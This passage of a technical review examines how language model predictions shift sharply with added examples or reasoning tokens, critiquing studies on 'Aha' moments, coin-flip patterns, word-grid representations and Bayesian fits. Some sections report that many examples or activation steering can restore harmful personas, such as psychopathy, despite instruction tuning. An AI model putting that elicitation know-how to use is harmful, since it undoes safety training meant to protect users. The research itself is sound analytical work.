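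d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "Aha!" moments, which they define more strictly. Earlier versions of the model must have consistently failed the problem and rarely changed direction on it, and the current version must do better in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Their detector identified such moments in 1.79% of samples. The rarity is partly a matter of definition, because a sudden insight doesn't count if an earlier version sometimes solved the same problem. The estimate is also noisy. With eight responses per problem and a shift in fewer than 3% of mathematics traces, the third condition will often depend on a single response.

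The researchers compared their results with those of two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and again found that mathematics traces with a shift were less accurate. But the paper gives inconsistent rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% at any temperature in the text and 4.96% in a table. The main evidence therefore comes from small models whose accuracy in mathematics rose by only four to eight percentage points during training. Models that write longer and better reasoning may make better use of their doubts.

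By contrast, the smallest model became more accurate in mathematics when it was prompted to reconsider. After it had answered, the researchers asked it again, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider," and its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy improved by less than half a percentage point in the crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour. The gains were larger when the model had been more uncertain about its next tokens in the first attempt.

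The model's own shifts didn't help in the same way when it was uncertain. Among the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were still 7 percentage points less accurate than those without. In the other four fifths, the gap was 23 points. The success of the added sentence doesn't prove that doubt itself helps, because the model also got a second attempt. Asking the same question again with a neutral sentence or no added sentence would show how much of the gain came from the instruction to reconsider.

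## How abruptly do predictions change as examples are added to a prompt?

Examples in a prompt can change a model's answer before it writes any reasoning. The change sometimes takes only one or two examples and sometimes builds up over hundreds of words. Published curves are often averages over many prompts, so they can look smooth even when predictions change sharply within individual prompts.

### Measuring the effect of one more example

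To measure the effect of the number of examples, a researcher keeps the question fixed, puts n examples before it, and records the probability of the answer that follows the rule in the examples. This probability depends on which examples the prompt contains and on their order, so the researcher repeats the measurement with M different prompts and takes the average:

p̄(n) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | e_{m,1}, …, e_{m,n}, q)

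Here q is the question, y is the answer that follows the rule, and e_{m,i} is example i in prompt m.

If the answer is a single token, researchers can compute its probability without sampling continuations, so most of the error comes from differences between prompts. If the probabilities with n examples have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, averaging over 25 prompts gives a standard error of four points. Comparing n−1 with n examples is usually more precise if each prompt keeps its earlier examples and gains one, because only the new example then changes the probability.

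### Patterns of heads and tails

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used coin flips as examples, so each example adds only one of two values. They believed they were the first to demonstrate such sharp changes in in-context learning. They mainly used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, but also tested later OpenAI models.

In the judgement task, GPT-3.5 had to judge whether a list of flips in the prompt came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. The researchers lengthened the list by repeating a short pattern and recorded the probability of the answer "Random". This probability was very high for short lists, but past a certain length it quickly became very low. The drop occurred with all nine patterns, though at different lengths.

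In the generation task, the prompt asked for 1,000 samples that might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm, and it already contained the first flips. The model had to continue the list. If 0 stands for heads and 1 for tails, one of the lists repeats 011:

011 011 011 011 …

There are 64 possible sequences for the next six flips. The researchers added up the probabilities of the three that match the pattern:

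| Next six flips | Relation to the pattern |
|---|---|
| 011011 | Matches, starting at the first flip of the pattern |
| 110110 | Matches, starting at the second flip |
| 101101 | Matches, starting at the third flip |
| 010011 | One of the 61 that do not match |

A fair coin would produce a match with probability 3/64, or 4.7%. The measure includes all three starting points because the list in the prompt can stop anywhere in the pattern. This slightly overcounts correct continuations, since only one of the three continues a given list correctly.

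As flips were added to the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914, a version of GPT-3.5, went from random-looking continuations to matching the pattern almost every time. The curves for text-davinci-003 were smoother for longer patterns and did not approach 100%. In an illustration with the pattern 001, the continuation still looks random after two repetitions (six flips), but the model repeats the pattern after four (twelve flips). The change is fast, but it may take more than one flip.

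The six-flip measure also makes the change look sharper than it is for a single flip. If the model gives each flip that fits the pattern a probability of 50%, the probability of six in a row is 1.6%. At 80% per flip it rises to 26%, and at 95% to 74%. The judgement task avoids this problem because its answer is a single token, and the change was sharp there too.

GPT-3.5's random-looking flips had fewer long runs of heads or tails than a fair coin would produce. The same tends to happen when people make up random sequences. Since the repeated 011 pattern contains no long runs, the model might produce a match more than 4.7% of the time without having picked up the pattern.

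OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 by January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment exactly. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results on the judgement task using an open model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

### Examples that contradict a learned rule

Models have often seen the minus sign used for subtraction, so they expect that meaning more strongly than they expect any particular pattern of coin flips. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026), a position paper, reports a small demonstration that two examples can be enough to override this meaning. The prompt gives 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, then asks for 8 − 3. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 5. When an unfamiliar symbol replaced the minus sign, GPT-3.5-Turbo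 also answered 11, so it could infer addition from two examples when the symbol had no learned meaning.

Chang also varied the number of examples on a set of problems with redefined operators:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 12% | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| Two | 35% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Four | 72% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
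| Eight | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chang calls these results a phase transition, but GPT-4's accuracy rises in two almost equal steps, by 45 points with the first example and 47 with the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo improves more gradually, by 12 points, then 23, then about 18 with each of the next two examples. The percentages also combine different problems, so an accuracy of 45% could mean that one example completely changes the answer to some problems and has no effect on others.

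In Chang's theory, the model follows the candidate rule with the highest score, which increases with the support from the examples and decreases with the logarithm of the number of examples. The theory predicts that too many examples will eventually bring back the old rule, but the accuracies in the table keep rising up to eight examples. The appendix gives no sample sizes and refers to a companion paper for the full experiments. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The demonstration shows that two examples can be enough, but it doesn't establish a general threshold at two.

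In another of Chang's tests, two examples were not enough to determine the rule. The equations 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20 are both correct if the minus sign means "add", but also if it means "subtract, then multiply by ten". When asked for 15 − 8, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 23, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70.

### How internal representations reorganise

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied what happens inside a model as it learns a new structure from its context. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a list of words by a random walk, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list. To predict a possible next word, the model had to infer from the list which words were neighbours.

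They measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words:

accuracy at t = Σ_{w ∈ N(w_t)} p(w | w_1, …, w_t)

Here w_t is the current word and N(w_t) is the set of its neighbours. To find out whether the model's activations also reflected the grid, the researchers averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and calculated the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

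A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy is low if neighbouring words have similar activations. It would also be low if all words had the same activation, but the researchers ruled this out.

As the list grew, the energy fell, and a two-dimensional projection of the activations began to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict the next word.

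The researchers describe the reorganisation as sudden, but accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, without jumping at a single word. They located the transition by fitting two straight lines to the curve. The transition came later on larger grids, and its position followed a power law. They tentatively compare this to percolation, the point at which randomly added links connect most of a network.

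The axis could account for some of the apparent suddenness, because the fit uses the logarithm of the context length. If accuracy rose steadily by 0.08 percentage points per word, it would rise by about 7 points between the 10th and 100th words and by 72 points between the 100th and 1,000th. These two stretches are equally wide on a logarithmic axis, so the steady rise would look slow at first and then fast, and fitting two lines to it would produce a bend. Averaging activations over 50 tokens blurs the timing further.

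A model can learn a new structure from its context and still keep the old one. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. With enough context, the model predicted the new neighbours well. But the two largest directions of variation in its activations still showed the normal order of the week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth.

### Copying or an internal map?

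A model could also predict valid next words by copying, as the induction heads described earlier do. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" must be a neighbour of "apple", so predicting it after "apple" again is always valid.

Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it because accuracy rose much more slowly than perfect copying would allow. Their formula gives the probability that a word has already appeared in a context of l words, if there are n words in total:

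p(seen) = 1 − ((n − 1) / n)^l

With 25 distinct words, this probability is already 87% after 50 words of the prompt. But the comparison only rules out a copier that works perfectly after one occurrence. Real induction heads may need several occurrences before they strongly affect the prediction.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the copying explanation by switching off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. With all heads active, the model's accuracy, averaged over 16 walks, reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Accuracy fell to about 60% without the four strongest induction heads and to about 40% without the top 32. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at about 85%.

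The grid in the activations remained without the induction heads, but it disappeared when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads, which copy information from each word to the next. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix neighbouring words together. In a simple simulation, taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours was enough to produce a grid. The map-like pattern may therefore be a by-product of copying. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since the previous-token heads are active from the beginning.

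*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models' activations also came to reflect the grid. The models predicted valid next words reliably when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and their answer came a few tokens later. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so a model can represent the grid clearly without reliably using it to predict the next word.

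They also gave the models examples of a rule based on positions in the grid, such as "move two steps down". On the smaller grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%. Leading closed reasoning models had some success without the coordinates but were also unreliable.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses both copying and a representation of the overall structure. They mixed segments of walks on a grid with segments of walks on a ring. When the mix was equal, the activations contained both structures in separate directions, which they think copying alone can't easily explain. The transition for the grid also came later when more of the text came from the ring, which they took as evidence that the two structures compete. But copying would also produce a delay,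 because a prompt that is half ring must be twice as long as an all-grid prompt to contain the same amount of grid text.

### Gradual changes and reversals

More context doesn't always make a model's activations reflect the structure in its prompt more closely. Lepori and colleagues found that, for some combinations of model and grid, the activations reflected the structure early on but less well later. In the experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues, the normalised Dirichlet energy should have fallen as the ring emerged, but it rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of ±0.076. The projection showed the ring more clearly at that point, so the two measures of the reorganisation gave conflicting results.

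*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) gave language models surprising examples that fitted a rule with a definite boundary, and found that their predictions changed gradually from question to question. A learner that adopted the rule would change its predictions on only one side of the boundary. The models' predictions changed less the farther a question was from the nearest surprising example. The estimated step at the boundary was 0.05 to 0.32 in log odds, and no estimate differed reliably from zero. This result compares different questions, so predictions could still change abruptly as the number of examples grows.

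Longer texts without demonstrations can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral and safety questions. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. In separate persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most changes in stated positions came in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing. When models read political texts, the effect of conservative texts generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens. But Geng and colleagues measured this at only three lengths, so a sudden change at one passage would have looked the same as a gradual one.

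### How averaging hides jumps

Suppose five prompts contain different sets of examples, and in each prompt the probability of the new answer jumps from 5% to 95% at a single example. The jumps come at the third, fifth, sixth, eighth and thirteenth examples. The average probability across the prompts then rises in five steps of 18 points, although each prompt has a jump of 90 points. With a hundred prompts, the average could look almost smooth.

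If all the jumps have the same size D and start from the same level p_0, the average is:

p̄(n) = p_0 + D × F(n)

F(n) is the share of prompts that have jumped by the nth example. The shape of the average curve therefore shows how much the timing of the jumps varies across prompts, not how sharp each jump is.

A sharp rise in the average is more informative, because an average cannot rise by more than the largest rise in any single prompt. If the average jumps 50 points at one example, at least one prompt jumped by 50 points or more at that example. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that sudden changes may be common during in-context learning and that researchers have missed them by averaging. Each of their own coin-flip curves follows one repeated pattern, which makes a jump easier to see.

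The suggestion is plausible, but a smooth average is just as consistent with gradual changes in every prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers need to publish the individual curves, or at least the largest change at a single example in each prompt.

Some averaging is hard to avoid in the word-grid experiments. The current word, and so the question, changes at every step, and the walk visits some words more often than others. Accuracy along a single walk can therefore jump up and down even if the model's knowledge of the grid grows steadily.

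### How order moves a jump

Chang's ambiguous equations show why the order of examples matters. A third example, 7 − 4 = 11, would rule out subtracting and multiplying by ten, which gives 30. An ideal learner choosing between the two rules settles on addition immediately if this example comes first, but remains undecided until the third example if it comes last. The final answer is the same in both cases, but the jump comes two examples later in the second.

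Shuffling the examples can help identify the cause of a jump in the predictions. If the jump moves with a particular example, the content of that example is probably responsible. If it stays at the same position whichever example is there, the number of examples is the more likely cause.

Real models can also respond differently to the same example depending on what came before it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the lower layers of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, represent each example partly based on the ones before it. Higher layers then combine these representations to identify the task. Changing the order can therefore change what each example contributes, particularly if the examples are ambiguous.

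The choice of examples can also have a large effect. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) replaced randomly chosen examples with ones retrieved from the training problems, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. In these settings, examples already did worse than a prompt without any. The retrieved examples were also much longer, so the drop may not be due to their content alone.

When the examples in a prompt change abruptly, the average of a model's predictions can adjust faster than their spread. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a model 1,000 random numbers centred on 300, followed by numbers centred on 700. The model's average prediction soon moved to 700. The spread of its predictions increased sharply after the switch and took longer to settle, so the model remained uncertain for some time after its average prediction was right.

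## Can the accumulation of evidence explain the sharp change?

Each example in a prompt can be evidence about what kind of text the prompt is. If that evidence builds up steadily, an answer's probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This Bayesian account describes average results well, but it predicts a steep rise over several examples. A jump at a single example or token requires either one very informative piece of text or a model that follows only its most probable hypothesis, and the published fits don't show that either is the case.

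### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained only to predict text can learn a task from examples. They suggest that the ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers it is reading a biography will predict the next word better. They call such a hidden property of a document a latent concept. A prompt that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was" points to the same concept, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

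In their account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) · p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and c is a concept. As the prompt gains examples, p(c | x) concentrates on the concept they share. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is the ratio of their starting probabilities multiplied by e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially with n.

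Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that each example carries enough information. This condition is needed because prompts contain transitions that are rare in ordinary text. Biographies, for instance, rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The information within each example has to outweigh the misleading effect of such transitions. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly. It also covers only the limit, so it doesn't show how abruptly the answer changes as examples are added.

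Small models trained on artificial text from five concepts behaved as the theory predicts, with accuracy rising as the examples became longer and more numerous. Examples did not help when the training text came from only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from it. The account therefore explains how a model selects a concept it already has, but not how it could acquire a new one. The curves also showed no sudden change. In their coin-flip study, Bigelow and colleagues point out that the error in this artificial setting falls steadily, without the flat stretches they found in GPT-3.5.

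### How the evidence adds up

Suppose there are only two concepts, c and its alternative c′. Bayes' rule gives the probability of c after reading the prompt:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for c′ removes p(x). Taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum:

ln[ p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) ] = ln[ p(c) / p(c′) ] + ln[ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ]

The log odds after reading the prompt are the log odds beforehand (the prior) plus the evidence. If the examples are independent under each concept, the evidence is a sum with one term per example. Equally informative examples then move the log odds in equal steps, so the probability follows the S-shaped curve described earlier.

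For example, suppose a list of coin flips comes either from a program that strictly alternates heads and tails or from a fair coin, and the initial odds are 1 to 999 for the program. Each alternating flip has a probability of 1 under the program and one half under the coin, so it doubles the odds. The probability of the program is 3% after 5 flips, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15, but no single flip raises it by more than 17 percentage points. For one example to raise the probability from 25% to 75%, the odds must grow ninefold, so that example must be nine times as likely under one concept as under the other.

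### The belief-dynamics equation

The belief-dynamics study by Bigelow and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) expresses this idea as an equation that researchers can fit to a model's answers. The concept c is a persona, such as a psychopath, and c′ is any behaviour that doesn't match it. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example contradicting a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. All the examples in their prompts match the persona, so the evidence for it should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

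Earlier research, however, had found that a model's prediction error on the nth example falls roughly as a power law, A/n^α, towards a fixed level. Adding up these terms for N examples gives approximately:

A · Σ n^(−α) ≈ A · N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γN^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues therefore replace N with N^(1−α). If α is 0, all examples count equally. If it is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before.

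The equation also covers activation steering, in which a program adds a vector to the model's internal activations while the model runs. To find the vector, the researchers average the activations for answers that match the persona and subtract the average for answers that don't. If the activations represent the persona along a single direction, adding m times this vector should change the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m. The complete equation is:

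log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, and the sigmoid of the whole expression is the probability of an answer that matches the persona. (An intermediate equation in the preprint has the opposite sign, which would make this probability fall as examples are added. The appendix uses a reversed sigmoid, which may be the source of the discrepancy.)

The two kinds of answer are equally likely when the log odds are zero, so that γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b). Solving for N gives the crossover:

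N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona's answer is already at least as likely as the alternative without any examples.

An invented case shows how the parts work together. Let b = −6, γ = 1.2 and α = 0.3, and let steering add either nothing or 2 to the log odds:

| Examples | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Log odds with steering | Probability with steering |
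|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 5 | −2.3 | 9% | −0.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 88% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 98% | 5.8 | 99.7% |

Steering moves the crossover from 10 examples to between 5 and 6. The same steering in the opposite direction would delay it to 15. Steering changes the model's answers more when the prompt is already close to the crossover. With no examples, it adds less than two percentage points to the probability, but with eight it raises the probability from 30% to 76%.

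Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. This description can't be confirmed from the equation, because a·m could equally be a fixed amount of extra evidence. The equation does predict that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that matches the persona is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so the model can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

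Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples. For each length and steering strength, they drew 100 random sets of examples and averaged the probability of the matching answer. For each persona, they used 29 steering strengths and fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages.

To test the equation, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the equation to the others and predicted the missing results. The table shows the correlation between prediction and measurement, along with the separate correlation for the crossover points where the study gives one:

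| Model and task | All averages | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits with a higher prior | 0.87 | – |

In the sentiment task, the model had to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the researchers swapped the meanings of the three labels. The same equation described the results, but the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. The 70-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to match a persona.

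These correlations are a weaker test of the equation than they appear. When fitting it, the researchers left out some steering strengths but never any numbers of examples, so every fit used results from the whole range of 0 to 128 examples. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the equation can fill in results for missing steering strengths, but not that it can predict a model's answers with 64 examples from its answers with up to eight. Many of the averages are also close to 100%, where almost any rising curve with the right crossover would fit.

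Steering followed the equation only at strengths between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. Beyond those ranges, the answer probabilities drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering was effective at only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their own method of finding the vector may have failed.

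The equation also compares only two concepts. In the sentiment task, which has three labels, these are the labels' normal meanings and their swapped meanings. With three or more concepts, a model could move from one to a second and then a third, which a single rising curve cannot describe.

### Is a steep S-curve a sudden shift?

The belief-dynamics study describes its learning curves as sudden. In the invented case above, the probability rises from 9% to 98% over 15 examples, and no single example adds more than 11 points. The change is fast, but it isn't a jump by the standard used so far, because the examples on either side of the crossover add almost as much.

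A logarithmic axis can make a curve look more sudden than it is, as it may have done in the word-grid experiments. Consider a model whose probability of the new answer is:

p(N) = N / (N + 10)

The first example raises this probability by 9 points, the second by less than 8, and every later example by less than the one before, so the curve has no slow start on a linear axis. But the log odds are ln N − ln 10, so on a logarithmic axis the same curve is a symmetric S, steepest at 10 examples. An S-curve on a logarithmic axis therefore doesn't show that the first few examples had little effect. Checking that requires the probabilities after zero, one, two and three examples.

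The choice of axis also affects what an S-shaped curve implies about the evidence. If the curve is a perfect S when plotted against N, every example adds the same amount to the log odds, whereas a perfect S against ln N means that every doubling of the number of examples does. The belief-dynamics study plots its curves against N^(1−α), which lies between the two. The researchers fit α to the data, so they are partly choosing the axis on which the curves look most like an S. The good fit is still informative, since one value of α has to work for all the steering strengths, but the S-shape is weaker evidence than it would be on an axis fixed in advance.

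The researchers also spaced the tested prompt lengths further apart as the prompts grew, ending with gaps of 16 examples. A jump at the hundredth example would appear only as a difference between the results at 96 and 112 examples.

### What the averages can hide

The fitted values are averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation describes these averages better than the raw data. As in the earlier example of five prompts, a smooth average could come from smooth individual curves or from sharp jumps at different points, and the equation would fit the average equally well in either case.

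Averaging can even create the discount on evidence. Suppose that every example adds 0.9 to the log odds in half of the prompts and 0.4 in the other half, starting from −6 in both:

| Examples | Faster half | Slower half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 95% | 12% | 54% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 94% |

The average is close to the invented curve with α = 0.3, although neither half has any discount. The log odds of the average rise by 0.76 per example over the first five examples, 0.47 over the next five and 0.26 over the following ten. A fitted α above zero may therefore reflect differences between prompts as well as a discount on the examples. The measured power law is ambiguous in the same way if it too comes from averages.

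The curves of individual prompts would show which is the case. If the equation holds for a single prompt, the log odds should rise in small steps that gradually get smaller.

Bayes' rule allows sudden jumps in probability, for instance when one more example in Chang's ambiguous equations eliminates one of the two candidate rules. The fitted equation cannot represent such a jump because it gives every example at the same position the same weight. A study that measured how informative each example was could test whether the largest jumps occur at the most informative ones.

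### A rival Bayesian equation

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different equation from the same starting point. Their practical version compares the task in the examples, with prior ρ₊, to the alternatives, with prior ρ₋. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each side gives to a correct example. If w is the probability that the model assigns to the right task after n examples, their equation is equivalent to:

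p(next example) = w · P₊ + (1 − w) · P₋

log odds of w = ln(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + K · n · ln(P₊ / P₋)

K is a fitted number that measures how efficiently the model uses each example. Here the log odds rise in a straight line with n, without any discount. The probability of the next example levels off at P₊, which can be below 100%. In the belief-dynamics equation, the probability always tends towards 100%, which suits yes-or-no questions about a persona better than tasks where the model keeps making mistakes.

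Arora and colleagues fitted their equation to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, a test that the belief-dynamics study did not run. The equation's average error, as a fraction of the average measured probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 and 0.114 for two power laws and 0.081 for a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. These results come from small models trained on artificial text generated from hidden concepts, so the test favoured an equation that assumes such concepts.

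The advantage disappeared on ordinary language models. When the researchers fitted the full curves for seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian equation, 0.160 for the logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Since equations that assume no concepts fit about as well, Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

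A Bayesian equation has the advantage that its fitted values can be checked against properties of the data. In the artificial text, all five concepts were equally common, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. K was generally higher when the examples were longer and so contained more information.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained to follow instructions. In the fitted equation, this training lowered the prior of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. The belief-dynamics equation implies the same. In the invented case, lowering b from −6 to −8 moves the crossover from 10 examples to 15 and leaves the final level unchanged.

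### Averaging over concepts or selecting one

In both equations, a concept's influence grows with its probability. In their coin-flip study, Bigelow and colleagues proposed a different process, model selection, in which the language model follows only the most probable hypothesis. A hypothesis with a probability of 49% would then have no influence, and at 51% it would determine the prediction. This would produce a true jump even if the evidence accumulated in small, equal steps.

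They took the S-shaped curves of GPT-3.5 as a sign of selection, because averaging produces a steady change without a flat start in their illustration. But the shape of the averaging curve depends on the prior. The repeating pattern in the illustration evidently has a prior of 25%, so two flips are enough to make it the more likely hypothesis. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, as in the alternating coin example above, averaging also produces a flat start followed by a fast rise.

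GPT-3.5's curves were steep but smooth, so the researchers added an intermediate version that raises each hypothesis's probability to a power τ and rescales the results to sum to one. With two hypotheses, this multiplies the log odds by τ. Tripling the log odds has the same effect on the curve as tripling both the prior log odds and the evidence from each flip. Answer probabilities alone therefore can't distinguish partial selection from averaging with stronger evidence. Distinguishing them would require an independent measure of how much evidence the model extracts from one example.

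The study's control experiments support part of the evidence account. When the flips were truly random, GPT-3.5's average probability of calling the list random stayed at about 60% in long lists. With repeating patterns it fell almost to zero, so the drop was a response to the pattern and not just to the length of the list. But a learner that considered only a fair coin and a few short patterns should have become almost certain that the random lists were random. A flat 60% fits a Bayesian account only if the model also considers many complicated non-random processes, so the account's predictions depend heavily on which hypotheses researchers include.

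An S-shaped curve does not by itself show that a model is weighing evidence. An older and much smaller OpenAI model, text-ada-001, also produced S-shaped curves, but its answer changed after about 50 flips for all nine patterns. A model weighing the evidence for each pattern would probably change its answer at different points for different patterns, as GPT-3.5 did.

### Could a forking token change the leading concept?

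In their work on forking paths, Bigelow and colleagues suggested that model selection might also explain forking tokens. On this view, the text so far supports several concepts, and a fork occurs when one more token changes which concept is most probable. They raised this as a question for future research and did not test it.

The idea fits some forks better than others. "Mia" is strong evidence for a text about Mia Sara, because texts about Robin Tunney would rarely contain that name at that point, so Bayes' rule would predict a large jump even without selection. The opening parenthesis after "weekly consumption" is harder to explain, since it seems to be weak evidence about the kind of text. Under selection, a weak clue could still change which concept is selected if two concepts were almost equally probable. The conjecture would therefore predict that forks at unremarkable tokens happen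 only near such ties, but the study did not measure how close the concepts' probabilities were.

It also didn't define the concepts. If "a text that ends with Mia Sara" counts as a concept, the explanation is circular, because a jump in the concept's probability is the same as a jump in the answer's probability. The persona experiments can't fill this gap either, because the researchers wrote all the examples and made them point in the same direction, whereas a fork occurs in text that the model is writing itself.

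To test the conjecture, researchers would have to name the candidate concepts before looking for forks, then track each concept's log odds without using the final answer. For instance, they could interrupt the text after every token and ask a different question whose answer depends on the concept. If the conjecture is right, the leading concept should change at the forking token, but not when they replace that token with one that doesn't lead to the new answer.

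## Why would generating text one token at a time produce sudden shifts?

When a model writes a reasoning trace, its context doesn't show that the tokens it has already written were chosen at random. If "Mia" had a probability of 40% and the program drew it, the model computes every later token from a text that contains "Mia", just as it would if someone else had written the name.

### How a model's own text affects its next answer

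*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) shows how strong this feedback can be. Welch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, 200 questions from the mathematics test MathVista. After the model answered, they repeatedly asked it to reason and answer again, with all the earlier text still in the context. In each round they added up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, a sum that is zero when the model is certain. The sum was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero from the second round on, which means the model gave its answer a probability of almost 100%. Welch and colleagues write that the model did not become more accurate, though they report no accuracy figures for the later rounds.

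The earlier reasoning and the earlier answer both stayed in the context, so either could have raised the confidence. Welch and colleagues partly separated the two in another experiment. For 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, they replaced every exact mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They then scored how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.14 with the original reasoning and 0.48 with the mentions hidden, close to the 0.50 that the model reached without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens gave only 0.21. Much of the misleading confidence therefore came from the answer's presence in the text. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where hiding the answer raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20,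 compared with 0.52 without reasoning, perhaps because a calculation can imply a result without stating it.

Mistakes can feed back in the same way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these replies contained, the less often the model got the hundredth turn right. Sinha and colleagues checked only whether the model added the right number to the previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the effect. The effect also can't depend on the model having generated the replies, since they were invented.

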